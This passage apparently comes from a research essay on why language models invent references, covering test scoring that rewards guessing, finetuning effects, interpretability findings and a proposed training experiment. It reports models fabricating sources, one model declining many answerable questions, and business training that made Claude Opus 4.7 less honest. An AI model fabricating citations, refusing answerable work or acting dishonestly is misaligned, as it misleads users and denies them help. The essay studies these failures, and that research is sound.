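The bound applies only to base models, and a developer could in principle train an assistant to answer what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a reference correctly would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

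They propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. For a threshold t, a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so the same guess, with a 10% chance of being right, would have an expected score of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8. These incentives affect a model only if developers train or select models to do well on the test.

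Finetuning can also more directly encourage a model to make things up. In an early experiment, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*) finetuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions with correct answers. Before finetuning, they asked the base model each question in many ways and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the finetuning data.

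The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and learning them made it worse at using what it already knew. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at the best stopping point and 25.8% once it had learned every example. On questions that the base model had reliably answered, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. When the researchers finetuned only on facts that the base model knew well, accuracy on those questions stayed above 98%.

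The experiment counted wrong answers to quiz questions, and most of the damage came after many passes through the data. But it raises the possibility that training on real references could teach a model to make up sources, which fits the suggestion that chat-format training may teach fabrication. Suppose a developer writes answers with five real references each, most of which the base model has never learned. The model then practises writing titles it can't recall, and it may learn to do the same when no one has checked the titles.

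### A mistaken sense of familiarity

A model can follow a norm against inventing references only if its activations indicate when it doesn't know a reference. Two sets of experiments suggest that they do.

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, computes some of its answers. By default, features that represent the assistant's role activate others that represent being unable to answer. When a prompt names someone famous, features for that person suppress this default and the model answers. The researchers could change these features directly to make the model answer as though it knew something it didn't.

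One naturally occurring error arose in the same way. When the researchers asked for a paper by a particular author, the model gave a false title, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed its default hesitation even though it could recall no paper. The slate-roof moss case is almost the same. A model may be familiar with the botanist and the journal, and together these may be enough to suppress its hesitation about the title.

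Other researchers found directions in a model's activations that distinguish known from unknown entities. Steering a chat model along them made it invent answers about unknown entities or decline to answer questions about known ones. They also found features that seemed to represent uncertainty and that predicted wrong answers.

These findings divide invented references into two kinds. In the first, the model's internal signals wrongly indicate that it knows the paper, so nothing triggers a norm against fabrication. In the second, the model writes the title despite some internal signal of uncertainty. Condemnation of fabrication in the training text could plausibly reduce the second kind by strengthening the link between uncertainty and declining to answer. It could reduce the first kind only by making the model more hesitant about everything.

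The evidence doesn't show how common each kind is. The researchers who studied Claude reported cases where their method worked. They were also unsure whether the model represents its own knowledge or just estimates which names are likely to be familiar. Post-training probably helped build the default, because the default begins with features for the assistant's role.

### How often models invent references now

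In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. The researchers looked up every title the models gave in four indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if they found no matching paper.

The models fabricated sources in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. The rate was 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model, and 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Among the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically got the first author right and made up the rest.

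Opus 4.8's rate was low largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that almost never declined, invented only 13.0%. The number and choice of passages varied between models, so this comparison is rough. But if Opus 4.8 had declined mainly where it would otherwise have invented a paper, its remaining answers should have been much more reliable. It seems to have learned to decline without learning equally well when it needs to.

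The models in the study mostly made up new references rather than repeating published fakes. Fifty of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference in print, but the models almost never reproduced it. The titles they generated bore little resemblance to the published fakes, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. The models could still have learned the general habit of fabricating references from fakes in their training data, and many of the published fakes may be too recent or too rare for the models to have memorised.

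Papers with invented references are becoming more common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an audit of three language-technology conferences, in which the share of such papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a check of 300 submissions to a 2026 machine-learning conference, in which 60 submissions contained at least one AI hallucination. Unlike training examples that come with a warning, these papers present fabricated references as genuine, and a model that trains on them gets no sign that anything is wrong.

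### What a spread from 4% to 59% reveals about training data

The AA-Omniscience test measures the same tendency with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model answers wrongly, answers in part or declines to answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

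A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users see many errors, because the rate doesn't account for how many questions a model answers correctly. The table compares four models. Some of its entries are calculated from a net score that Artificial Analysis also publishes, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers (% of all questions) | Wrong answers (% of all questions) | Hallucination rate (%) |
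|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | about 57 |

Fable 5.2 guesses on a larger share of the questions it misses than Opus 5.5 does, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it misses fewer questions. LFM3-1.7B, a model with fewer than two billion parameters, guesses on only 8% of the questions it misses, so a model can be cautious without knowing much.

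Leading developers presumably all train on large amounts of web text, with much the same editorials and misconduct rules condemning made-up facts and sources. If so, something else must explain most of the difference between a model that guesses 4% of the time and one that guesses 59% of the time. One candidate is the setting that controls how long a model reasons, since Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort, with identical training data.

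A comparison with Google's previous generation supports the same conclusion. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on an earlier version of the test. The questions have changed since then, but probably not enough to explain a fall from 88% to between 4% and 11%. Web text about fabrication can't have changed that much between the two models either. The most likely explanation is a change in post-training, although Google may also have changed its pretraining data.

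Condemnation may still have an effect despite these results. These models might all guess more often if developers had removed all such condemnation from the training data, and nobody outside the companies can check. The questions are also about facts rather than references, and a model could treat the two differently.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

Training that never mentions honesty or sources can also make a model less honest, as the business training of Claude Opus 4.7 did. That training was also meant to make the model resist other agents that tried to exploit it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.7's successor, Opus 4.8.

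Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a retail business, the new model no longer showed the concerning behaviour that testers had seen in Opus 4.7. It also earned less, because it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. The training had apparently produced both the business skills and the dishonesty. A model that learns to haggle practises withholding what it knows and doubting what others claim, and it may carry these habits into other tasks.

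The system card gives no measurement that separates the effect of this training from that of the other changes between the two models. Anthropic trains its models directly to decline when they are unsure and to avoid inventing sources, so it would also be a mistake to credit the removal for Opus 4.8's low rate of invented references. Anthropic classes a fabricated citation as a failure to judge what the model knows, and treats lying under pressure as a separate problem. On four tests of factual knowledge, Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.7, mainly because it abstained more often. Its net score, which penalises wrong answers, was about the same.

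A developer who tried to prevent fabrication by looking only for documents about invented sources would not have found the training that made Opus 4.7 less honest. Data on subjects that seem unrelated to honesty might weaken the effect of text that condemns dishonesty.

### An experiment on text about fabrication

None of the experiments described so far varied documents about fabrication. The closest ones varied text about AIs in dilemmas, reward hacking or insecure code. Their results may not apply to fabricated sources, because a model can choose whether to cheat more easily than it can tell whether it is remembering a title or inventing one.

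Researchers could test this directly by training four versions of the same model. They would first remove text about invented sources from the corpus, so that the web's existing condemnation of the practice did not confound the comparison. They would then add the same number of synthetic documents to each version's training data, with the same range of formats and lengths.

| Version | What the added documents contain | Example |
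|---|---|---|
| Control | Advice on formatting and ordering references | A guide explains how to list moss surveys by year |
| Condemnation | Rules, editorials and news stories that call invented sources misconduct | An editor rejects a moss survey because three of its sources do not exist |
| Careful AIs | Accounts of AIs that cite only what they know, without quoting their answers | An article describes a library assistant that never pads its reading lists |
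| Admitted ignorance | Requests for sources, with answers that stop where the writer's knowledge does | A botanist names two papers on mosses and writes that they know of no others |

The control documents discuss references because familiarity with a subject can improve behaviour by itself. The condemnation documents should describe fakes without printing any.

The researchers also need to know what each model could have learned. They could invent 2,000 obscure subjects, such as the lichens of a fictional island, and write a few scholarly papers on each. Each paper would appear once, ten times or a hundred times in the training text. Every model would train on the same papers, and the added documents would never mention the test subjects. After training, the researchers would ask each model for five references on every subject, though many subjects would have only two papers. They would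 repeat the requests in a chat, in a bibliography file and in footnotes for a grant application.

The researchers should count both the titles that a model invents and the real papers that it leaves out, because a model that always declined would invent nothing. They could also test whether the model can recognise its invented titles by asking it, in a new conversation, whether each paper exists. If the model accepts a title, it probably could not tell that the paper was fake. If it rejects the title, it had some ability to tell but wrote the reference anyway. A learned norm against fabrication should reduce the number of titles that the model rejects much more than the number that it accepts.

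Detecting a small effect, such as the difference between fabrication rates of 50% and 45%, with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 independent requests per version. The researchers should also train each version several times. At the roughly $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues spent, three runs of each version would cost about $420,000. Training an existing base model on the added documents would cost far less, but it would be too late to filter the data that model had already been trained on.

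Later training needs to vary too. One set of copies could get ordinary instruction tuning. Another could be finetuned on complete lists of real references that the base model does not know, to test whether training on accurate answers teaches a model to invent references, as Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. Two more sets could go through reinforcement learning, one with a penalty for each invented reference and one without. If the four versions differ before the reinforcement learning but not after it, the scoring rule matters more than the documents.

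Existing evidence suggests that examples of admitted ignorance would have the largest effect, because they give the model practice at saying it doesn't know, a step that academic papers leave out. They would probably also make the model decline more requests that it could have answered. Condemning fabrication would probably do little on its own, especially for papers that appeared only once in the training data, where the model may be unable to tell that the title it gives is false. If condemnation reduced the fakes that a model can recognise and left its lists of real papers intact, that would be good evidence that a model can learn a norm from disapproval alone.
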